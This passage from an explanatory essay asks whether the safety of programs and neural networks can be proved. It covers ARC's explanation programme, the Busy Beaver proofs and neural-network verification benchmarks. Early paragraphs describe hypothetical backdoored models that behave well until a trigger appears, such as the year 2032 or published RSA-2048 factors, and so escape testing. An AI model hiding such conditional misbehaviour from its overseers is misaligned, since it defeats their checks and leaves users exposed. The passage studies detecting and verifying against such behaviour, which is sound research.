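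Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC used to think it might have to accept some facts about computations without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and to measure only facts about the data, preferably the simplest ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for simpler facts that explain it. The explanation would be about as large as the network and grow along with it during training, so no one would have to decide which behaviour to explain.

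This is a reasonable answer to where to draw the line, but it makes the first part of the job harder. Christiano concedes that the plan now looks much more ambitious. ARC has not yet tested how well it can separate facts about the data from the workings of a model.

Matolcsi's other main objection concerned rare triggers. The motivating example in the *Low probability estimation* section of Hilton (2025) is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling would miss this if none of the test inputs suggested that date, but an analysis of the weights might find it. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways of estimating such low probabilities in small transformers. Matolcsi pointed out that the method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to cause the event and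 then corrects for that bias. The later results on random networks are more encouraging, but they don't show that the method would work on a trained model.

Some triggers would defeat even a perfect estimator. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The chance that a random test input contains those factors is practically zero. An estimate of practically zero chance of misbehaviour would therefore be correct, and training the model to lower that estimate would hardly change the model. It would still misbehave once somebody published the factors. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases but had not proposed one.

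In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

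## Do the impossibility theorems block proofs about particular programs?

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem concern all programs at once, but someone who wants a proof usually has one program in mind. How much they matter in practice depends on how often individual programs turn out to be beyond proof. Programs that nobody designed would be a better test of this than verified software, whose programmers had reasons to think it would work.

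The Busy Beaver problem supplies such programs. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó considered every Turing machine with n internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1, starting on a tape of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never halt. But S(5) is a single number, and Turing's theorem doesn't rule out finding it. For any finite list of machines, a correct table of answers exists and a program could look them up, but the difficulty is proving that the table is correct.

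### 181 million machines

A five-state machine has up to ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule gives a symbol to write, a direction and a next state, so there are 20 possible rules for each combination. A combination can also have no rule, and the machine halts if it reaches one that doesn't. With 21 options for each of the ten combinations, there are 21^10 machines, or about 16.7 trillion.

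Most of these machines are duplicates that differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. A program can avoid these duplicates by starting with an empty table of rules, running the machine until it reaches a missing rule, and only then trying each way of filling it in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this is the record, someone had to prove that every other machine either halts by then or never halts. An online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge, most of whose members have no academic post, took this on in 2022. In spring 2024 a member known only as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq. Blanchard and colleagues break it down by method, roughly in the order of use:

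| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Loop detection, including short runs that halt | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram closed position sets | 6,005,142 |
| Repeated word lists | 6,577 |
| Finite automata | 23 |
| Weighted finite automata | 17 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |

About 48 million of the machines halt, and running each one until it stops proves that it does. The other 133 million never halt, which can't be proved by running them.

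Coq checked a proof that none of the methods ever gives a wrong verdict, then ran the methods itself. The whole proof takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The original proof that S(4) = 107, published by Allen Brady in 1983, met a lower standard. Brady studied printouts of the last few machines and reported that he was satisfied none would halt. Coq has now confirmed his result.

### Detecting a loop

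A two-state machine is enough to show how loop detection works:

- A0 (in state A, reading 0): write 1, move right, switch to B.
- A1: write 1, move right, stay in A.
- B0: write 1, move left, switch to A.
- B1: missing, so the machine halts.

If we number the cells from the starting point, the first eight steps are:

```
step    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
rule    A0   B0   A1   A1   A0   B0   A1   A1
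cell    0    1    0    1    2    3    2    3
```

The method needs only this record, not the contents of the tape. It looks for a sequence of rules that occurs twice in a row, here A0 B0 A1 A1. A repeat alone proves nothing. The earlier machine that builds an unbroken block of 1s uses rule A1 many times in a row as it crosses the block, then reaches the end and does something else. So the method also compares where the head was when each sequence began. Two cases prove that the machine never halts:

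- The head was on the same cell both times. The machine is going round in a circle.
- The head was as far right as it had ever been both times, or as far left both times. The cells beyond it were then all 0, and the machine will repeat the same steps forever while drifting along the tape.

The example is of the drifting kind. At steps 1 and 5 the machine is in state A, with only 0s under the head and to its right. During steps 1 to 4 it never moves left of where it began. Steps 5 to 8 must therefore repeat steps 1 to 4 two cells further right, steps 9 to 12 must repeat them another two cells along, and so on, so the machine never uses rule B1.

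Some drifting machines step back into cells they wrote earlier. The proof still works for them, because what they wrote there in one round matches what they wrote in the round before.

Records of just 130 steps settled 175,318,263 machines, almost 97% of the total.

### Building a closed set from small windows

The next machine has three states and never settles into a loop:

- A0: write 1, move left, switch to B.
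- A1: write 1, move right, stay in A.
- B0: write 1, move right, switch to C.
- B1: write 1, move left, stay in B.
- C0: missing, so the machine halts.
- C1: write 1, move right, switch to A.

The machine sweeps back and forth over a growing block of 1s, and each sweep is longer than the last. To prove that it never halts, we have to show that it never reads a 0 in state C.

The method of n-gram closed position sets does this by finding an invariant. It describes each situation the machine can be in by a small window around the head. With n = 1, a window contains the state, the symbol under the head and one symbol on each side. The starting window is 0[A0]0.

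When the head moves left, the symbol at the right edge drops out of view, and the program adds it to a list for the right-hand side. When the head moves right, a new symbol comes into view there, and it must be one from that list. A second list does the same job for the left. Both lists start with just 0, because the tape is blank. The search then goes like this:

1. From 0[A0]0, the machine writes a 1 and moves left. The 1 is now at the right edge, the head is on a 0, and the new symbol on the left can only be 0. The next window is 0[B0]1.
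2. From 0[B0]1, the machine writes a 1 and moves right. The new symbol on the right can only be 0, so the next window is 1[C1]0.
3. The program carries on like this. Whenever a list gains a symbol, it goes back over the earlier windows, because they may now lead to new ones.
4. It stops when no new windows appear.

For this machine, it ends with 11 windows:

```
0[A0]0   1[A0]0   1[A0]1   1[A1]0   1[A1]1
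0[B0]1   1[B0]1   0[B1]1   1[B1]1
1[C1]0   1[C1]1
```

These windows cover everything the machine can do, and none of them contains C0, so the machine never halts. Two of them, 1[A0]1 and 1[B0]1, never occur in the actual run because they would need a gap in the block of 1s, but including them doesn't invalidate the proof.

If a window with a missing rule appears, the method is inconclusive, and the proof uses wider windows or another method instead. This basic version settled about 5.1 million of the five-state machines. Another 887,000 were settled by adding to each cell a short record of the states in which the head had visited it.

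### The last few machines

The other methods describe the tape differently. Repeated word lists treat a pattern that occurs several times in a row as if it could occur any number of times. Finite automata are simple pattern recognizers, and weighted ones also keep a running count, so they can relate the lengths of two stretches of tape. People found these 40 automata in advance, some after weeks of computer search, and Coq only had to check them.

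That left 13 machines that needed individual proofs. A search program by Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, had already failed on all of them in 2003. One of them, Skelet #10, runs two counters that write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and would halt only if the counters went out of sync. Skelet #17 was the last to be solved, and its proof takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

The most striking case is Skelet #1, which ends up in a drifting loop like the one in the two-state example, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps of apparent chaos. A computer running a billion billion steps a second would take more than 10^26 years to get there. The loop has a period of 8,468,569,863 steps. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found it with what they call accelerated simulation, in which a program works out a rule that sums up many steps and then applies it in one go. This differs from simulation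 in the sense used so far because it skips almost all the steps. Maja Kądziołka then proved in Coq that the machine never halts.

People have also proved that a machine halts when nobody could ever run it to the end. The six-state record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers of 2 (2^2^2…) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. A Coq proof shows that the machine halts.

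### Antihydra

None of the five-state machines turned out to depend on a hard open problem in mathematics, but some six-state machines do. The best known is Antihydra, which members of the group identified in June 2024. Its behaviour comes down to a rule for whole numbers. If x is even, the next number is 3x/2, and if x is odd, it is (3x − 1)/2. Starting from 8, the sequence begins:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, 1021, 1531

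Antihydra halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. We can track this with a score that starts at 0, goes up by 2 for every even number and goes down by 1 for every odd one. The machine halts if the score reaches −1. The 14 numbers above include eight even and six odd ones, so the score after them is 10.

Half of the numbers should be even in the long run, so the score should rise by about half a point per number. To estimate the chance of halting, suppose a coin toss decides whether each number is even or odd, and let p be the chance that the score ever falls one point below its present level. Half the time this happens at once. Otherwise, the score rises by 2 and must then fall by 3, which has a chance of p³. So p = ½ + ½p³, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

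From a score of 10, the machine halts only if the score falls by 11 points, which has a chance of 0.618^11, or about 1 in 200. People have followed the sequence much further. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of halting at 0.618^1,073,720,885, which corresponds to a score of more than a billion. Written as a decimal, that probability has more than 224 million zeros after the point.

The estimate is still a heuristic argument, like those in the previous section, rather than a proof. The starting number 8 determines every later number, and nobody has shown that the even and odd ones keep behaving like coin tosses. Such estimates have gone badly wrong. Blanchard and colleagues mention that a poor model can give a 100% chance of halting for a machine that people have proved never halts.

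The rule also resembles the Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd x with 3x + 1. The Collatz conjecture is notoriously hard, and mathematicians expect Antihydra to be hard for similar reasons.

People have proved how the machine's tape changes from one number in the sequence to the next, but they haven't been able to prove that the odd numbers never get too far ahead.

### The six-state machines in 2026

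The Busy Beaver Challenge calls machines like Antihydra *Cryptids*. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists nine six-state Cryptids that almost certainly never halt, and at least ten that almost certainly do. Running a machine in the second group would eventually give a proof, but it would take far too long. Another machine has an estimated 3 in 5 chance of falling into a loop and a 2 in 5 chance of halting.

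Removing duplicates leaves about 33 billion six-state machines. On 30 October 2026, 608 of them were still undecided if machines with equivalent halting problems are counted once, or 1,303 if each machine is counted separately. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the figure was 1,326 at the end of 2025 and almost 1.5 million in May 2023.

AI systems did a good deal of the recent work. The list shrank from 999 machines to 797 during September, and that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a newsletter, names the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor. There were also results on related problems:

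- For machines with two states and five symbols, a contributor used GPT-6 and the AI prover Aristotle to settle 22 of the last 59 cases in Lean. In November, mxdys confirmed all 22 in Coq.
- In Fractran, a programming language whose programs are lists of fractions, Claude Opus 4.6 proved that the last 140 undecided programs of a certain size never halt.

AI systems have also become good at reproducing the older proofs. An early test on the first 100 lemmas of the proof that S(4) = 107 had a success rate of 58%. In February, *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the proof's 260 lemmas. In July, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate almost all of the S(5) proof into Lean, according to another issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). The proofs for two machines, Skelet #17 and Skelet #1, were translated last.

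### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Larger machines can express famous problems. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so nobody can prove the value of S(25) without settling the conjecture. A conjecture by Paul Erdős can be expressed with only 15 states.

Some machines run forever, but the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove that they do. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost everything they use. A machine can go through all possible ZF proofs one by one and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem ZF can't prove this. ZF also can't prove the value of S(n) when n is the size of this machine. A proof of that value could be extended to a proof that the machine never halts, by working through S(n) steps and showing that the machine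 is still running.

In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a 7,910-state machine that ZF can't prove either halts or runs forever. By August 2025 the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, four people reduced the record to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 states between 11 and 21 October 2026. Two of them used ChatGPT to find their machines, and Claude helped formalize the last three machines.

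Ordinary mathematics is enough to prove the value of S(5), so the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson had conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20). He later said, in a comment on his blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, that he should lower his guess, whatever it had been.

These machines are predictable in the everyday sense. Anyone who believes that ZF is consistent expects the 215-state machine to run forever, and can prove it by adding that belief as an axiom. Whether a machine's behavior is provable also depends on the theory. In November, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mathstodon, a contributor used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine that halts only if another set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. New Foundations can't prove that this machine runs forever (unless it is inconsistent), but ZF can.

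### Predictions that nobody will ever know

In 1963 Radó called the search for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", but Brady found the value twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. Blanchard and colleagues proved it, and they predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They are partly joking, since they say they are continuing a "long standing tradition".

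Their prediction has a more solid basis than the earlier ones did. Anyone proving the value of S(6) has to deal with Antihydra and the other Cryptids, whereas no five-state machine posed a problem of that kind. But a hard problem can still be solvable, as the Riemann hypothesis was. It was open for more than 160 years before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

### From ten rules to large programs

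The census is good evidence that people can prove things about programs that weren't designed for proof. Nobody designed these machines for any purpose, and people have settled every five-state machine and all but a tiny fraction of the six-state ones.

But the high success rate is weak evidence about useful software. Most of the machines are trivial, and almost 97% of them had halted or shown a loop within 130 steps, whereas large programs are large because they do something complicated. It may be more relevant that going from ten rules to twelve was enough to produce Antihydra, since a program with a million lines has room for many problems like it.

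Programmers can often keep such a problem from mattering. Suppose a program has to follow Antihydra's rule. If it also counts its steps and gives up after a million, we can prove, without knowing anything about even and odd numbers, that it always stops. A random machine has no programmer to add a counter.

The census also covers only the blank starting tape, whereas most software has to handle many inputs. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether some five-state machine is universal when it can start on other tapes. If one is, no algorithm could tell for every starting tape whether that machine halts. Undecidability can therefore affect a single program if that program accepts arbitrary input.

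A web browser runs scripts from any page the user visits, and no algorithm can tell for every script whether it will finish. The browser's makers could still try to prove that no script ever reads a password saved for another site. They would need an invariant that holds whatever the script does, but they wouldn't have to know which scripts finish.

Even when a proof exists, it can be very long. The proof for Skelet #17, a Turing machine with only ten entries in its table, takes almost 700 lines per entry. People wrote the xv6 kernel to be understood, and its proof took about 240 lines per line of code. A table entry is not equivalent to a line of code, and most of the five-state machines needed no proof of their own. But when a program has no design to explain why it works, whoever writes the proof has to discover the reason.

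## Does proof stay affordable for trained neural networks?

Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained neural network, so proving something about one requires discovering why it works, as with the hardest Turing machines. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent such proofs, because an ordinary network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all.

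The dispute is therefore about how much computation a proof needs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10^7,398 such images. As described earlier, Yao argued that every known way of confirming safety needs something close to an exhaustive search in the worst case. Developers of verification tools reply that real networks are rarely the worst case, and that one calculation can often rule out a vast set of inputs.

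### A logic puzzle inside a network

Suppose a network is made of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into 0, and linear inequalities describe its allowed inputs and forbidden outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

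One half shows that a network can contain any SAT puzzle. The earlier example had four conditions that can't all hold: "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "a or b" as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

which is 0 when a and b are both 0, and 1 otherwise. For "not b" it uses 1 − b. The network then adds up the results for the four conditions. With inputs of 0 and 1, the total reaches 4 only if all four conditions hold, so anyone who can tell whether it ever reaches 4 has solved the puzzle.

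But the network's inputs can also be fractions. If a, b and c are all ½, this network outputs 4, although the puzzle has no solution. The construction therefore needs an extra part that detects fractions. The one Katz and colleagues used let through every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with |x − ½|, which equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. A network can compute it as ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x).

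The other half of the proof has to show that every "yes" has a short certificate. A forbidden input would work only if it had a reasonable number of digits, and nobody had shown that one like that always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of whether each ReLU passes its number on or outputs 0. With that list, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard fast method, can check whether a forbidden output is possible. It also follows that every "yes" has a short forbidden input.

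The problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also stays hard if every weight is one of three values. It becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

### When safe networks have no short proof

A network is safe if no allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Deciding whether a network is safe is the opposite of the question that Katz and colleagues asked, so it is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most experts believe, then no proof system with a fast checker has short proofs for all safe networks. For any fixed power of the network's size, some safe networks would need a proof longer than that. Every safe network still has some proof, since a computer could go through every combination of on and off states of its ReLUs.

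We can infer little about a particular network from this, because the hard examples were deliberately built to contain logic puzzles. Training might produce networks that are much easier to check or just as hard. The theorem doesn't rule out either possibility, so we need experiments to find out.

### Bounds, lines and splits

Most verifiers send ranges through the network instead of numbers, as abstract interpretation does for ordinary programs. The simplest example is a network that computes

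|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. Each of the two units gives something between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The method went wrong because it allowed both units to reach 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Splitting on the sign of x fixes this. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, only the second unit can be nonzero, and the sum has the same range. But each unit whose input has an uncertain sign may need its own split, so k such units can lead to 2^k cases.

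We can often avoid splitting by putting each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines, a technique called *linear relaxation*. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When we add these two lines, x cancels and leaves 1. This gives the right upper bound without a split because both lines are written in terms of the same x.

The lower line for ReLU(x) can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. With a slope of ½ for ReLU(x) and −½ for ReLU(−x), the two lines cancel and give the correct lower bound of 0. With slopes of 1 and 0, the bound would be x, which can be as low as −1. A verifier therefore has to choose the slopes well to get a tight bound.

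Sometimes even the best lines aren't enough. Take

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

again for x between −1 and 1. This is 0 when x is negative, rises to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6.

1. The first unit is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second is at least (2x − 1)/4. The difference between these lines is 0.75 for every x, and no other choice of slope does better. This doesn't prove the claim.
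2. We split on the sign of x. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so h(x) is 0.
3. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs exactly x. The second unit is now at least (2x − 1)/2, so h(x) is at most ½.

Both cases are below 0.6, which proves the claim. Two uncertain units could have produced four cases, but the second unit never needed a split. This combination of bounding and splitting is called *branch and bound*. It splits a case again only if the bound isn't good enough.

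The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. It tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network, and builds the splits into the calculation of the bounds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Graphics processors let it work on many cases at once. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods based on ranges can make "stupid mistakes" when the ranges are too loose, but says they work well in practice.

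### Advice for avoiding a collision

The first serious test involved networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: stay on course, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right.

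Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this couldn't rule out a mistake in a case between the ones they tested. A network with 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible combinations. Earlier specialized tools had worked only on networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, corrects these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after correcting it five times. The number of nested splits always stayed well below 300, the total number of ReLUs.

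They tried ten properties. One was that the networks never advise staying on course when the other aircraft is directly ahead and certain further conditions hold. Reluplex took about three and a half hours to prove this for all 42 networks it checked. Another property limits the score for staying on course when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Proving this took about four and a half days for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four others. It also ran out of time trying to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height.

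Two of the properties were false. One failure was a fault in a network, which the engineers planned to correct by retraining. The other affected 35 networks and came from an error in the specification. People later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

By 2026 these problems had become easy. In that year's competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47.

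### The 2026 competition

The competition, known as VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The total is flattering because a single set of 1,080 problems, all about very small networks, makes up almost a third of it. Without that set, the share is 91%. The individual sets vary much more:

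| Networks | Parameters in each | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

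The difficulty of a proof depends mainly on how many units have an uncertain sign. The largest network, VGG-16, was not the hardest to verify, partly because some of its problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves the sign of most units certain. One competition set demonstrates the effect with a network rewritten to compute the same function with more uncertain units. The two best tools solved all 120 problems in that set, but the third-placed tool solved only 94.

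No tool proved any of the 45 traffic sign properties, and all 36 answers were counterexamples. The traffic sign networks round many of their internal numbers to +1 or −1, which makes their output jump.

The shares don't measure how often verification works on typical problems, because the organizers of several problem sets left out cases that a simple method could prove. Still, a deliberately basic entry settled 1,551 problems, almost half the total, though the judges marked 14 of its answers incorrect.

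Developers can also make proofs easier to compute by training a network so that its bounds stay tight. One set of problems in the competition used image classifiers trained this way, and the results show the method's limits. The standard version of a CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 84% of test images correctly. For 66%, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right and would stay right if every brightness value changed by up to 2/255. A wider version labeled 85% correctly, but the share with a proof fell to 60%. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the wider version's images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. When the change could be as large as 8/255, the standard network labeled only 57% of images correctly and had proofs for 35%. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this set, chose 60 problems from these classifiers to cover a range of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

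These results also depend on the verifiers being right. The judges can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually cannot check a claim that none exists. Some sets therefore contain hidden counterexamples, and in one of these sets the judges marked an answer from α,β-CROWN incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked incorrect. The organizers want tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate checker can confirm, as SAT solvers do.

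AI has made verification tools easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no answers marked incorrect.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention mechanism multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, then uses softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. A pair of straight lines bounds these operations less tightly than it bounds a ReLU. Researchers are still working on better bounds, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), for example, addresses softmax.

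The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and get about 60% of images right. Given 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved for 123 of the 200 images that changing every brightness value by one level couldn't change the label.

Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 were safe. But the people who prepared this set had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so the set can't show whether a tool approves networks too readily. ACT settled far fewer problems than α,β-CROWN on several other sets and had ten answers marked incorrect, so its perfect score here needs confirmation.

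Widely used language models have billions of parameters, many thousands of times more than these transformers. The length of their answers is also a problem. Each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, so a claim about a whole answer may cover hundreds of runs of the network, often with a random choice after each one.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tries to put an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe answer instead of ruling it out. According to this paper, earlier work on certifying transformers mostly dealt with small changes to the input, and adapting the standard methods for rare events to language models was still an open problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates transformers to automata, simpler machines that mathematicians understand well. Neither approach proves what a full-size language model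 will write.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

The methods so far make no use of why a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding this could make proofs shorter. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, has described its own research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

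Researchers trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all inputs.

Each network gives a weight to every number it reads and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

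This allows a much shorter proof. Because the network averages the contributions of the numbers, a mixture of several smaller numbers can't do more harm than repeating the most harmful one. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in last place (which plays a special role in the network) and one other. There are fewer than 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose these.

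An even shorter proof considers two numbers at a time and assumes the worst about the rest. The trade-off looks like this:

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third saves much less additional work and loses another 25 points.

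The third proof's guarantee is so much lower because it takes the worst case of different parts of the network separately. Suppose one part adds y to a score, another subtracts y, and y can be anything from 0 to 63. The two always cancel, but their separate worst cases, 0 and −63, add up to −63. Gross and colleagues knew which parts of the network hardly vary, so they rearranged the sums to reduce this gap. Without this step, a proof of about the same length would have guaranteed only 35%.

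When they compared networks using the same type of proof, they could prove higher accuracy for those whose weights more closely matched the simplified description.

### The cost of unexplained noise

The simplified description never fits the network exactly. A product of several matrices decides the weights, and it consists almost entirely of one pattern, which gives larger numbers more weight. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest looks like noise and hardly affects the answers.

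A proof still has to account for the noise, and it must allow for the worst case wherever there is no explanation. If a hundred small errors could each be +1 or −1, their sum would typically be about 10 in size, but without more information about the errors, a proof must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and let the errors combine in the worst way, the error bound for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee on accuracy worthless.

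The same thing happened in a part of the network that contributes very little to its answers. A careful bound on the noise there gave a provable accuracy of 63%, while a more standard bound that took almost the same amount of computation gave only 0.0003%.

More layers make a proof's error bound looser. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build, in principle, a proof about a network's behavior from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the network's activity into features that several layers share. Each layer's error bound is the previous layer's bound, multiplied by the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, plus any new error. If each layer could triple a difference, an error in the first layer would add about 59,000 times its original size to the bound ten layers later. The new errors come largely from units that respond to several features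 at once.

Other follow-up work has been limited to small tasks with a clear mathematical structure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the ReLU layer works in networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. Earlier studies had treated that layer as a black box.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn more general operations of this kind, such as combining two ways of shuffling five objects. It obtained useful guarantees for most of the networks it tested. In one example, a proof based on its explanation of the network guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed only 0%. This suggests that compact proofs can also test how well people understand a network, a use that *Evaluating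 Explanations* (2025) discusses.

Gross and colleagues suggested that replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones, like the mechanistic estimates described earlier, might get around the noise. A short proof also needs an explanation to start from, and the no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether surprising behaviour always has one. Even if it does, finding the explanation may be infeasible in some cases, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient test will find.

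### What the proofs are about

Most of the properties in the competition concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. Proving this for 200 images doesn't prove it for any others. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, since a network that labels every image a cat is robust too.

Proofs stay close to one input partly because wider regions take longer to check. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network around five inputs, with different limits on how far each value could move. For one of these inputs, a limit of 0.01 took 6 seconds and a limit of 0.1 took about four hours, since the wider region leaves more units uncertain. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, and succeeded only on small networks.

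Some proofs cover a whole range of situations. Examples include the ACAS Xu properties and a set of properties in the competition that require controllers to keep a system safe from every state within given limits. But these networks have only a few inputs, each a quantity such as a speed or an angle, so engineers can write down what they want the network to do.

This is much harder for language, as the set of 1,080 sentence problems shows. Some of the sentences come from a collection of questions asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the question by type. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers. A proof then shows that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

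α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662. A counterexample is a list of numbers that may not match any sentence, so it doesn't necessarily reveal a question that would fool the network. A proof, in turn, doesn't cover a rewording that falls outside the box. And even if the network recognizes the question every time, the chatbot could still answer that it is human.

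## Does a proof about the program hold for the machine in the world?

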